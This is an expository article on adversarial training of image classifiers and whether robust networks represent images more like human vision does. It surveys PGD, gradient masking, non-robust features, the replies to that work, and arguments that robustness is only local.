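# Whether adversarially robust models learn more human-aligned representations

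## What adversarial training is and how networks are compared with people

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to keep its answer the same when its input is altered by small changes designed to fool it. Researchers developed it as a security measure, but later noticed that it also seems to make networks process images more like people do in several respects. They disagree about how deep the resemblance goes and what produces it.

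### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this work, has 1,000 categories in its standard version. A neural network computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic units, governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. The activity that an image produces in a layer is a representation of that image. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for the last layer before the scores, which gives a list of numbers R(x) for each image x. The network weights and adds up these numbers to classify the image. The distance between two such lists measures how differently the network treats the two images.

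The loss, L(θ, x, y), grows as a network with parameters θ gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. The input gradient measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel value, with the parameters held fixed. It has one number per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest.

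An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker can build one using the input gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) with a picture of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They shifted every pixel value up or down, according to the sign of the gradient, by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then classified the panda as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture.

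Such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so moving each by 4/255 of its range can shift the sum as much as moving about 2,360 values across their full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so training on it gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a handwritten-digit network that misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on noise left that error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

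### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on one image. The outer minimisation searches for parameters that keep the average loss low under these perturbations. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm used here is the largest change to any single pixel value. Its common alternative, the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

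Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) describes a common ImageNet setting with a budget of ε = 4/255 and three steps of size α = 2ε/3. On a scale of 0 to 255, each pixel value can move by up to 4 levels in total and by about 2.7 per step. For one training image, the procedure runs as follows.

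1. Start from the image itself or from a random point within the budget. Take a pixel value of 120, which may end up anywhere from 116 to 124.
2. Compute the input gradient and move each value one step in the direction of its sign. If the sign is positive, 120 becomes 122.7.
3. Recompute the gradient at the new image and step again. If the sign is still positive, the value reaches 125.3, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it back to 124.
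4. Do this once more. The gradient may have changed sign by now, in which case the value drops to 121.3.
5. Update the network's parameters on the altered image, with the original label.

The three steps can together cover 8 levels, the full width of the permitted range. Each step requires a separate forward and backward pass through the network, so this version of adversarial training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training.

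PGD could miss a far worse perturbation elsewhere in the permitted range. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but very similar losses. This is good evidence that attacks of this type would not find much worse perturbations, but it does not prove that no perturbation would succeed.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

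A network can also appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist close to the image, but following the gradient does not lead to them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one published classifier whose scores were so extreme that its loss gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD fail. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient and made the attack work, without changing any classifications.

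Gradient masking was once widespread. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They found no sign of masking in adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it. The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list include one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and attacks that succeed less than 100% of the time even with no limit on the perturbation. Passing these checks is reassuring, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the checks do not catch every case.

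AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for any new defence, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and shorten their steps when progress stalls. The FAB attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a category boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. On more than 50 published models, the combination almost always found lower robustness than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models.

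Gradient masking matters for comparisons with people because a network must actually be robust before robustness can explain why it is human-like. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to drop seven networks with a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex because altered or masked gradients prevented AutoAttack from running on them. They suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of these designs.

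Robustness is a matter of degree. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled figures for the 30 ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard with a budget of 4/255. On average, these models correctly classify 73.1% of unaltered images, about 8.5 percentage points less than standard models of the same architecture, and 46.7% of images under AutoAttack. Swin-L, one of the stronger robust models, still fails on more than a third of attacked images. Robustness also holds only for a given norm and budget. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a network trained at 16/255 did worse than a similar one trained at 4/255 against attacks of 4/255, but better against attacks of 8/255.

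### Two senses of "alignment"

In vision science and closely related parts of machine learning, alignment means agreement with human or animal perception. Hoak and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which a model's internal representations mirror biological vision. In AI safety, an aligned system is usually one that acts on what its designers or users intend. A classifier could match human perception perfectly and have no aims, and a system that perceives exactly as people do could still pursue, or be used for, ends they reject. Experiments on robust image classifiers measure alignment with perception, so applying their results to alignment with intentions requires a separate argument.

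### Measures of agreement with people

Even in the perceptual sense, calling a network "human-aligned" says little until someone names the measure.

In a two-alternative similarity task, a person looks at a reference image and two altered versions of it, and picks the version that looks closer to the reference. The network's choice is the version whose representation is closer to the reference's. Its score is the share of trials on which its choice matches people's, with chance at 50%. The task tests whether distances between the network's representations follow perceived distances, typically for modest distortions of a single image. It does not test where the network places the boundary between categories, such as dogs and wolves.

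Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compare the category judgements of networks and people trial by trial. A network scores 1 when its category for an image matches one participant's choice, and 0 otherwise. People differ among themselves, so no network could reach 100%. The best agreement a model could reach given those differences is called the noise ceiling. They estimate its lower bound by predicting each participant's answer from the majority vote of the others who saw the same image, and its upper bound by including that participant in the vote. In their data the bounds were about 86% and 88%, so a network at 70% would be about 16 points short of what is attainable, rather than 30. Easy images inflate plain agreement, because two accurate observers will agree most of the time simply by both being right.

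Error consistency corrects for that. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, and subtract the overlap that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Suppose a person gets 75% of 160 silhouettes right and a network gets 54%. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 52% of the images. If they agree on 104 images, or 65%, then κ is 0.27. A κ of zero means that they agree no more often than independent observers would, which is strong evidence against a shared strategy. A high κ is weaker evidence for a shared strategy, because different strategies can produce the same errors. The measure also ignores which wrong answer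 each observer gave, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a truck count as consistent.

The correction for accuracy is incomplete, too. In the silhouette example, κ could not exceed 0.56 even if the network failed on every image that the person failed on, because their accuracies differ. Adversarial training changes accuracy, so it can change κ just by changing this maximum. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend using images that people get right half the time, which removes the distortion. They also show that the measure is noisy. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, and many published differences between vision models are not statistically significant, although the general gap between people and machines remains.

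The measures so far use images chosen in advance, whereas model metamers are generated for the network being tested. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural input does. Engstrom and colleagues describe the basic method, which starts with noise or an unrelated picture and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent until its representation approaches that of a target image. If people cannot recognise the target in the result, the network is ignoring differences that matter to them. Metamers test for this directly, but they do not test whether the network is sensitive to differences that people ignore, for which adversarial examples are better suited.

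A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models classify it differently and confidently, so at least one of them must disagree with any given person. Reznik and colleagues search for images x that minimise −log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x), where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to categories A and B. Such images can reveal disagreements that a random sample of photographs would almost never contain. But when people must choose between A and B, each answer matches exactly one of the two models, so the two agreement rates on those images always add up to 100%. The comparison therefore shows which model is closer to people, but not how often either model would disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

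Networks can also be compared with brain recordings instead of behaviour. Researchers record from a monkey's visual cortex while it looks at images, fit a linear regression from the network's activations to the neural responses, and test the fit on new images. Brain-Score, a widely used collection of benchmarks, covers four stages of the visual pathway (V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT) along with behavioural tests. A good prediction means that the network contains the information in the neural responses in a form that a linear regression can read. It does not show that the network uses that information to classify images, because a regression on thousands of units may pick out a combination that plays no part in the network's decisions. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) therefore compares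 only the direction in each representation that best separates two categories, and corrects the result for noise. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) adds a stricter standard, that a model's pattern of alignment across brain regions should resemble the pattern found between one brain and another.

A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It may rank small distortions as people do but draw its category boundaries in different places. It may also contain a lot of brain-like information but use other information to classify images. Even two analyses of the same recordings can give different results, because some capture the overall geometry of a representation and others capture only which images are close neighbours, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) explains. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared how Brain-Score's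 benchmarks rank models and found that the behavioural benchmarks agree with one another far more than the neural ones do. Averaging all the benchmarks can therefore hide most of the interesting differences.

### Three views of the resemblance

Engstrom and colleagues hold that robustness acts as a prior, a built-in preference about what to learn. A network that must ignore changes people also ignore will be pushed towards features that people use. Reznik and colleagues see robustness as a local constraint, which fixes a network's behaviour near its training images but leaves its category boundaries unconstrained elsewhere, where they often differ from people's. A third view is that robust training is the wrong method, and that larger models, more varied data or generative training (learning what the images of each category look like, and not only how to tell the categories apart) bring networks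 closer to human vision.

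## The view that robust training gives networks human-like features

The argument that robust training makes networks more human-like comes largely from papers that Aleksander Mądry's research group at MIT published in 2018 and 2019. The group argued that ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial training keeps the network from relying on many of these imperceptible patterns, and the group expected the patterns it used instead to be closer to the ones people use.

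### Gradients and large perturbations

The argument began with an observation about input gradients. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the gradients of standard and robust networks as images, using MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the objects, even though the researchers had only rescaled and clipped the values for display. There are several competing explanations for this effect.

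Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a far larger budget than in training. On a standard network, the result looked like the original image with added noise. On a robust network, the result often looked like a member of another category, and blending it with the original gave a fairly smooth transition between the categories. They called these experiments exploratory. Their evidence was a set of example images, and they did not measure how people judged them.

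### A worked example of robust and non-robust features

To explain why the two kinds of network might learn different things, Tsipras and colleagues invented a simple classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature usually matches the label, and d others are only weakly related to it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

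With 100 weak features and η = 0.3, any one feature alone gives the right label about 62% of the time. Their average, however, has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it gives the wrong label only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, towards the wrong label. The average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁, so training for accuracy alone will favour the weak features.

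An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can give each weak feature a mean of −0.3y, so that their average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can also move x₁ from 1 to 0.4 but cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone keeps its 95% accuracy. In this problem, x₁ is a robust feature and the other 100 are non-robust.

No classifier can be highly accurate on both untouched and attacked inputs from this distribution. An attacked input on which x₁ is right looks exactly like an untouched input from the opposite category on which x₁ is wrong, so a classifier that gets the untouched input right must get the attacked one wrong. Because x₁ is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, a classifier with an error rate of δ on untouched inputs can be right on at most 19δ of attacked inputs. At 99% ordinary accuracy, that is at most 19%. More training data would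 not raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself.

This bound holds for any classifier, but it does not determine which one training will find. To prove what training finds, Tsipras and colleagues assumed that the weak features were slightly stronger, with η of at least 4/√d, or 0.4 when there are 100 of them. Under that assumption, ordinary training of a certain linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. A linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) later extended the theory to a network that learns several categories from sparse robust features and dense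 non-robust ones. It proves that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones.

### Two altered training sets

Whether real photographs contain such features is an empirical matter, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to test. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two categories labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robust if this remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

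$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as the first. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. The features that the robust network used now matched the label, while anything left over from the random image had no systematic connection with the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with a standard network. They then used ordinary training to train new networks on each set and tested them on the original test images.

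| Training method and images | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images built with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images built with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

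Changing only the training images was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network, so adversarial vulnerability cannot come only from the training method or the architecture. The network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because the altered images differ from the test images.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They perturbed each image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target category, then relabelled it with that category. The perturbations stayed within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value if spread evenly. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other they always used the next category on the list, so cats were labelled "deer" and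 dogs "frog". New networks trained on these images got 63.3% of the original, correctly labelled test images right in the random version and 43.7% in the shifted one. Guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version gives the stronger evidence. In that training set, the visible shape of a cat consistently goes with the label "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real cats deer and get almost nothing right. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the true label fell to 5.8% and the shifted label rose to 65.5%. The perturbations made with a standard network must therefore have contained patterns that people do not notice but that occur in real photographs of deer and help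 to identify them.

This would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from that set. They also concluded that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation of its decisions cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person.

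### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper, and several repeated parts of the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) records no failed replications, although two of the replicators were sceptical at first. The disagreement was mostly about what the results meant.

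The perturbations might have contained faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the mislabelled images using only ten features known to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random version, so robust features explain some of that result, and a more powerful classifier might have found more of them. Accuracy was 6.8% after training on the shifted version, which is below chance, so the shifted result is much safer evidence for non-robust features.

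Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network but left the answers of ten others unchanged. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD attacks transferred to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, and his attacks only 0.8% of the time. He then used these perturbations to make a training set with shifted labels. A network trained on it gave the true label on 2.5% of test images and the shifted label on 75.9%, so it had learned only the visible shapes. He also tested a simple problem with solid black and solid white images, for which a robust classifier exists, and found that ordinary training on noisy labels still produced a network that tiny perturbations could fool.

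In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD, the network gave the true label more often than the shifted one with ℓ2 perturbations (33.2% to 27.3%), but less often with ℓ∞ perturbations (23.7% to 40.4%). Networks can learn from the invisible patterns, but whether they rely on them more than on visible shapes depends on the set-up.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without any perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained only on these images, labeled with the first network's wrong answers, got 49.7% of the test images right. He concluded that wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

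In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's point and said they had never meant to trace all adversarial examples to useful features. They replied to Wallace that a network can only pass on useful features if it has them, and that the labels on Nakkiran's mislabelled images also match a network's answers but teach nothing useful. This is a good reply to the claim that any consistent set of wrong labels would work. But Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is not enough to prove that the patterns are invisible. A network that labels a horse on grass as a frog may only be passing on a visible feature, the colour green. The evidence for invisible patterns comes from the small size of the perturbations together with the shifted labels.

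The formal definition held up less well in the exchange than the experiment did. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. Such mixtures could not have produced the shifted-label result, because the attack would flip only their useless part.

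Later research accepts that useful non-robust features exist but narrows what follows from this. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds them in medical image collections, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use them from "adversarial bugs" that do not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and described them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. These features can also cause errors without an attacker, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which they mislead standard networks while robust networks do better. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a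 rival explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than a layer has dimensions.

"Patterns people cannot see" is also a little too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. People may therefore notice some of what the network responds to when asked to look for it, even if they would never use it to name the object.

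### Robustness as a prior

If standard networks use patterns that people ignore, adversarial training might be a way of choosing which patterns a network learns. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two categories whose images form Gaussian clouds around μ and −μ, with the same spread. The best standard classifier weights each direction by μᵢ/σᵢ², the mean divided by the variance. Directions with little variance get large weights, so a small push along them can change the answer. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, and for small budgets, robust training leaves the means alone but replaces each variance σ² with a larger one:

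$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If two directions have the same mean but variances of 1 and 0.01, a standard classifier gives the second 100 times the weight of the first. When 1/λ is 0.1, the robust variances are about 1.19 and 0.14, and the ratio of the weights falls to about 9. The robust classifier still uses the data, but it also has a built-in preference against directions in which a step that is small in the attacker's norm makes a large difference.

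Engstrom and colleagues generalized this idea, proposing that designers choose a set of changes that people ignore and train the network to ignore them too. They compare this with convolutional layers, which designers introduced so that networks would treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. Small pixel changes are one such set, the one for which a training method already existed.

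They tested the proposal on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On ImageNet images this is again about 2 levels out of 255 per value. They ran gradient descent on the pixels without the extra constraints that researchers usually add to make such images look natural.

- **Inversion.** Match the representation of a target image, as when making a model metamer. With a standard network the result still looks like the starting image. With a robust network it resembles the target, even if the target belongs to a category that the network never saw in training.
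- **Visualisation.** Pick one of the numbers in the representation and adjust the image to make it as large as possible. A standard network gives abstract patterns. A robust network gives recognisable ones, with the same number producing the same concept from different starting images. The test photographs that activate that number most strongly show the concept as well.
- **Manipulation.** Do the same starting from a photograph, but stop as soon as the chosen number exceeds all the others. This adds the feature, such as stripes or red limbs, and leaves most of the photograph as it was.

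Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the first result was just a by-product of robustness to tiny changes. They tried to match the target's representation while keeping the adjusted image close to its starting point. This was easy with a standard network, but with the robust one they could not get a close match until they allowed changes much larger than those used in training. Training on small perturbations had altered how the network responded to large ones, which is the best evidence in these papers that robust training affects the network's behaviour beyond the neighbourhood of the training images.

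### Image synthesis with one classifier

A network trained only to classify can also serve as an image generator if it is robust. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, first drew a blurry random seed x₀ from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the images of the desired category y. They then took 60 gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in that category:

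$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y)$$

For ImageNet they set ε to 40, more than ten times the training budget. With small variations, the same method sharpened low-resolution pictures, turned sketches into something like photographs, and filled in missing patches by raising the score of the image's category while penalising changes outside the patch. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a network can produce recognisable images of a thousand categories without classifying them especially well.

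It is less clear how realistic the images were. On ImageNet, the method got an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score rewards images that another classifier labels with confidence. The method did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their images being in effect adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too. The high Inception Score is therefore poor evidence that the images would look realistic to people.

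Later researchers used robust gradients as a component of larger systems. *MAGIC* (2022) synthesises images by inverting a "quasi-robust" classifier, which is trained against only small adversarial perturbations so that it stays accurate. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and reports better images than with a standard classifier.

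### From what people ignore to what people notice

All of this work relies on the same inference. Tsipras and colleagues reason that "we also expect humans to be invariant to these perturbations", so robust networks should be closer to human vision. Engstrom and colleagues add that networks which share people's invariances "thus are encouraged to use similar features". The argument is that people do not notice small perturbations and a robust network does not respond to them. Because the network must still tell the categories apart, it has to use features that survive the perturbations. People use such features too, so the network will come to use the features that people use.

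The premise that the network ignores small perturbations is only roughly true. The robust ImageNet model of Engstrom and colleagues classified 57.9% of unaltered images correctly, and 35.2% under attack. Perturbations of the size it was trained to ignore still changed its output for about four in ten of the images it had classified correctly.

The last step is the larger problem, because many features survive small perturbations and people use only some of them to name objects. In the worked example, x₁ is robust because its values are large compared with the attack, and nothing connects it with human perception. Santurkar and colleagues found a real example in an ℓ∞-robust classifier they trained to tell horses from zebras. It appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, which is easy to see and hard to remove with a small perturbation but does not make an animal a horse. As a result, their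 attempts to turn zebras into horses did not work as intended.

This view needs evidence that, among the features that predict the label and survive small perturbations, robust networks mostly learn the ones people use. Recognisable inversions (images reconstructed from a network's representation) are some evidence, since they show that the representation keeps much of what people see in an image. They do not show that a network and a person would change their answers at the same point as one animal gradually turns into another. To test that, researchers have to show people and networks the same large changes and compare their judgements.

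## The view that robustness is local and leaves categories unaligned

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of each training photograph, and nearly all possible images lie outside those neighbourhoods. Reznik and colleagues argue that a network can therefore withstand the attacks it was trained against and still divide images into categories differently from people. They accept that robust networks share some sensitivities with human vision, but hold that this overlap does not establish where the category boundaries lie.

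### How much of the image space the training covers

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10 the closest such pair was 0.212 apart, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. If one image of that pair fades steadily into the other, their two neighbourhoods cover only the first and last 15% of the fade. Unless another training image lies close by, the training objective does not determine where in the middle the label should change. In Restricted ImageNet the closest pair was 0.180 apart, leaving aside a few duplicate and noisy images. The budget they list for that dataset is 0.005, which leaves about 94% of the fade uncovered. Most pairs in both datasets are further apart than these.

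Yang and colleagues took these measurements for a different purpose. They wanted to show that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images, as they do in the worked example of Tsipras and colleagues. They proved that if all categories are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of size r. Their proof constructs one:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

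Here 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images that the data source can produce for category i, and the classifier picks the category whose set contains the image nearest to the input. An image from category i is at distance 0 from 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ and at least 2r from every other category's set, so 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is still the nearest set after any change smaller than r.

This classifier fully meets the robust objective, but it classifies every image outside those sets by pixel distance, which is not how people recognise things. A classifier can therefore be perfectly robust even if its boundaries are unrelated to human perception.

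More training photographs would fill the gaps only slowly. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, within the larger space of possible pixel values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that training within balls around the data uses examples inefficiently. According to *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), the balls cover a vanishingly small fraction of the region around the surface when many directions lead off it. In high dimensions, most of that region is almost a ball's radius from the surface, and a point that far out falls inside a ball only if a training image lies almost directly beneath it.

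The geometry means that robust training doesn't guarantee human-like boundaries, but it doesn't prove that robust networks differ from people. A network's architecture and the patterns it has learned carry over to new images, so its behavior isn't arbitrary where the training objective doesn't constrain it. Engstrom and colleagues found that robust training altered how a network responded to changes much larger than those it was trained to resist. Only experiments can show whether robust networks acquire human-like boundaries anyway.

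### Ignoring changes that people find decisive

An ordinary adversarial example is an image altered in a way that people ignore but that changes a network's output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the reverse failure, in which the output stays the same after a change that people find decisive. They built an invertible ImageNet classifier, which keeps all the information in an image but uses only 1,000 of its output numbers to classify it. Its error rate of 29.5% was close to that of common networks at the time.

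Jacobsen and colleagues took the 1,000 class scores that an invertible network gave one image, combined them with the outputs it did not use to classify a second image, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class scores as the first. They found the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier, by adjusting an image's pixels with gradient descent. They attribute the failure to the standard training loss. A network can minimise this loss using any information that is sufficient to predict the label, so training does not push it to use the rest.

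Those were standard networks, and the inversions of Engstrom and colleagues suggest that robust training reduces this problem in a network's internal representation. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found that robust training can still make the problem worse in the final classification. They attribute this to using pixel distance as a stand-in for visual similarity. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that ignored every change of that size would classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while a network trained to ignore only smaller changes might still change its answer because of an imperceptible one.

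Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that would make people give image x a different label. A robustness budget above ε*(x) forces the network to ignore a change that matters, while a budget below it leaves the network free to react to changes that exceed the budget but do not matter. A distance measure that placed every image closer to all members of its own category than to any member of another would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

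They tested the idea on MNIST, the only dataset on which networks could then withstand large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another category, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

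On the automated images that people now saw as a different digit, a standard network gave the new label 51% of the time. Five networks with different defences did so only 8% to 27% of the time. Another network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of all 100 automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels. The network kept those labels for 96% of the automated images, including ones that people now saw as a different digit.

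Some of this is true by definition, since a network whose classification stays the same under every change of up to 0.4 must also keep it the same when such a change turns one digit into another. The perturbation limits used for photographs are far smaller, for example 4/255, or about 0.016, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is not yet apparent on complex images.

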